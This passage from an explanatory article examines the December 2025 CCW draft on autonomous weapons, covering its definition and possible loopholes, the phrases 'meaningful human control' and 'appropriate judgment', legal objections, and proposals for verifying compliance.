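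Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as other states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could then write stronger rules, but probably without the countries that build the most advanced weapons. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. Even members may leave when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states recently withdrew from the landmine treaty because they feared Russia.

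### The draft applied to three ways of fixing a target

The drafts give a fair idea of how the future instrument would treat launched munitions, though it may differ from them. The table combines the December 2025 limits with in den Bosch's 4 September explanation of the definition, recorded in a United Nations transcript. "Permitted" means only that the draft adds no restriction; the ordinary law of war still applies.

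| How the target is fixed | Result under the draft | Words that decide it | Result with the ICRC's additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners set coordinates for a target they chose | Permitted | "Select", because people made the selection | Permitted |
| An operator picks the target in flight | Permitted, but restricted if the munition can also search by itself | "Is capable of" | The same |
| Software searches for a class of targets | Restricted, or prohibited if nobody can foresee and contain the effects | "Cannot be anticipated and limited" | Prohibited if the class is people, or objects that are not military by nature |

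A munition sent to a set of coordinates may still be part of an autonomous weapon if software produced those coordinates. In the earlier example, an uncrewed carrier finds a truck and sends the truck's position to a munition, which selects nothing itself. The December draft defines an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. The carrier and munition together would probably meet that definition, so their owner could not avoid the restrictions by dividing the job between two machines.

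The definition depends on what the system can do, in den Bosch said, not on its purpose or main function. A munition whose operator picks the target would therefore count as autonomous if it had a fallback search mode, even if its crew never planned to use that mode. This definition is easier to test than the Pentagon's, which refers to what a weapon is "intended" to do.

Delegations also asked what "specific group of targets" means, and in den Bosch explained that it is a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category and the system decides which objects to attack, the weapon is autonomous. The Pentagon's directive makes almost the same distinction. *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement of the American position, also distinguishes a specific target or group from targets that the operator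 "has not expressly intended to strike". The United States can therefore accept most of the definition while rejecting new rules for the weapons it covers.

A small change in the definition could create a loophole. In November 2024 the draft covered systems that "identify and/or select, and engage" a target, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The December 2025 draft uses "identify, select, and engage", so it covers only weapons that do all three by themselves. If software finds a truck and chooses to attack it, but an operator must first confirm that the object is a vehicle, an army could claim that a person identified the target and that the weapon therefore falls outside the definition. Sari would prevent this by dropping "identify" and treating identification as part of selection.

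The clause on anticipating effects is also open to argument. In the earlier calculation, a munition that wrongly flagged 2% of civilian vehicles as targets had an 8% chance of attacking at least one of the four expected to enter its search area. A lawyer for the army could argue that the army anticipated the effects because it knew the odds. A critic could reply that nobody anticipated an attack on the particular driver who was hit. The draft sets no maximum probability, area or search time, so two states could apply the same words to the same munition and reach opposite conclusions.

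### Meaningful control and appropriate judgment

Campaigners have asked for "meaningful human control" since 2013, when the British group Article 36 proposed the phrase. The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and those that target people, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

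A commander who carefully chose the limits for a 40-minute search could satisfy the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" even with no way to recall the munition. Most supporters of "meaningful human control" would object, because nobody could respond if a bus entered the search area. By contrast, an operator with a nominal veto has a form of control but no time to use judgment.

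"Judgement" and "control" therefore address different failures, and the December draft sensibly includes both in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The adjectives "meaningful" and "appropriate" are less helpful, because neither sets a limit for a commander on how long a search may last. "Meaningful" at least implies a minimum level of human involvement, while "appropriate" could in some circumstances mean very little.

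Türkiye told the meeting on 4 September that the phrase should not be read as requiring constant direct control or setting new legal standards. Sari would leave the phrase undefined if states cannot agree on the details, because a poor definition could mislead the governments that apply it. The rules would then have to rely mainly on numerical limits on area, time and attacks, and states have not agreed on any numbers.

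### Is existing law enough?

Opponents of a treaty can point out that the law of war already applies to every autonomous weapon. It binds the people who use such weapons and prohibits indiscriminate attacks, whether a person or software aims the weapon. New restrictions could also rule out weapons that hit fewer bystanders than the shells they would replace.

The countries whose restraint matters most may not join any agreement. China, Israel, Russia and the United States declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain in February 2026, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The article also quotes Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, warning that multilateral talks could become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities".

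Supporters reply that general duties let each army decide too much. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches", and the same short search is already treated differently under British and American policies. Under existing law, each attack is also judged separately, while shared limits on area and time would reduce the risk that builds up over many flights. According to Anews, the UN human rights office has also warned that unless states ban autonomous weapons that target people, criminals and armed groups could obtain them more easily.

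Sari thinks the ICRC asks people to do something impossible. Under existing law, attackers must do what is feasible to verify a target. He divides verification into four steps, which are gathering information, checking its reliability, deciding whether that kind of object is a lawful target, and confirming that the particular object is the one to attack. A person who chooses a particular launcher can finish all four before firing. When the munition searches for a class of target, a person can decide beforehand that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but only the munition can check whether the object below it is a launcher or, in his example, an ice-cream van.

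The ICRC wants users to be satisfied, when they activate a weapon, that every possible strike will be lawful. Sari replies that users have no particular object to verify at that point. If people had to make every legal judgment themselves, no autonomous weapon could comply, yet the ICRC proposes to ban only some of them.

His argument is strong for a long search over a wide area but weaker for a five-minute search of a small field that a scout has just checked, because people have already verified nearly everything the munition could find there. The ICRC intends its limits to keep searches close to the second case.

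For other searches, Sari considers three solutions. The munition could return the decision to an operator, which he thinks would defeat the purpose of autonomy. It could make the legal assessment itself, but current software cannot weigh civilian lives against military advantage. Or it could break off whenever an attack would require a judgment it cannot make, such as when it detects people nearby. He accepts that this would waste many flights. This last solution is the easiest to turn into a rule, but it protects only the people the sensor detects.

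### Checking a rule about software

A government that signs a treaty will want to know whether its rivals are obeying it. Inspectors can count missiles, but the difference between a munition that waits for approval and one that attacks by itself may be a single setting. A state could show inspectors a munition that waits for approval and change the setting the next day.

Inspectors would learn only a little from reading the software, because source code reveals little about how a neural network will label a particular truck. Türkiye said on 4 September that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. Other governments have good reason to agree, since an enemy who knew what the software looked for could build better decoys. Inspectors would learn more by testing the munition on many trucks, but the tests would also reveal its weaknesses.

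States could instead keep evidence that outsiders examine only after a disputed strike. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed such a system in 2013. An army would store a record of each attack and compute a short digital fingerprint from it. It would publish the fingerprint at once and keep the record secret. If another state later complained, an investigator could open that one record and check it against the fingerprint, since an altered record would produce a different one.

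The method can reveal later tampering, but not an attack the army never recorded or false data it entered at the time. An expendable munition would also have to transmit its record before impact, which jamming might prevent.

A treaty can work without inspections if states see little to gain by cheating. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, and no army is known to have used such weapons widely since. But armies had limited use for lasers designed to blind people. A munition that keeps searching for targets after jamming cuts its link is far more useful, so a government would have more reason to cheat and to suspect its rivals of cheating.
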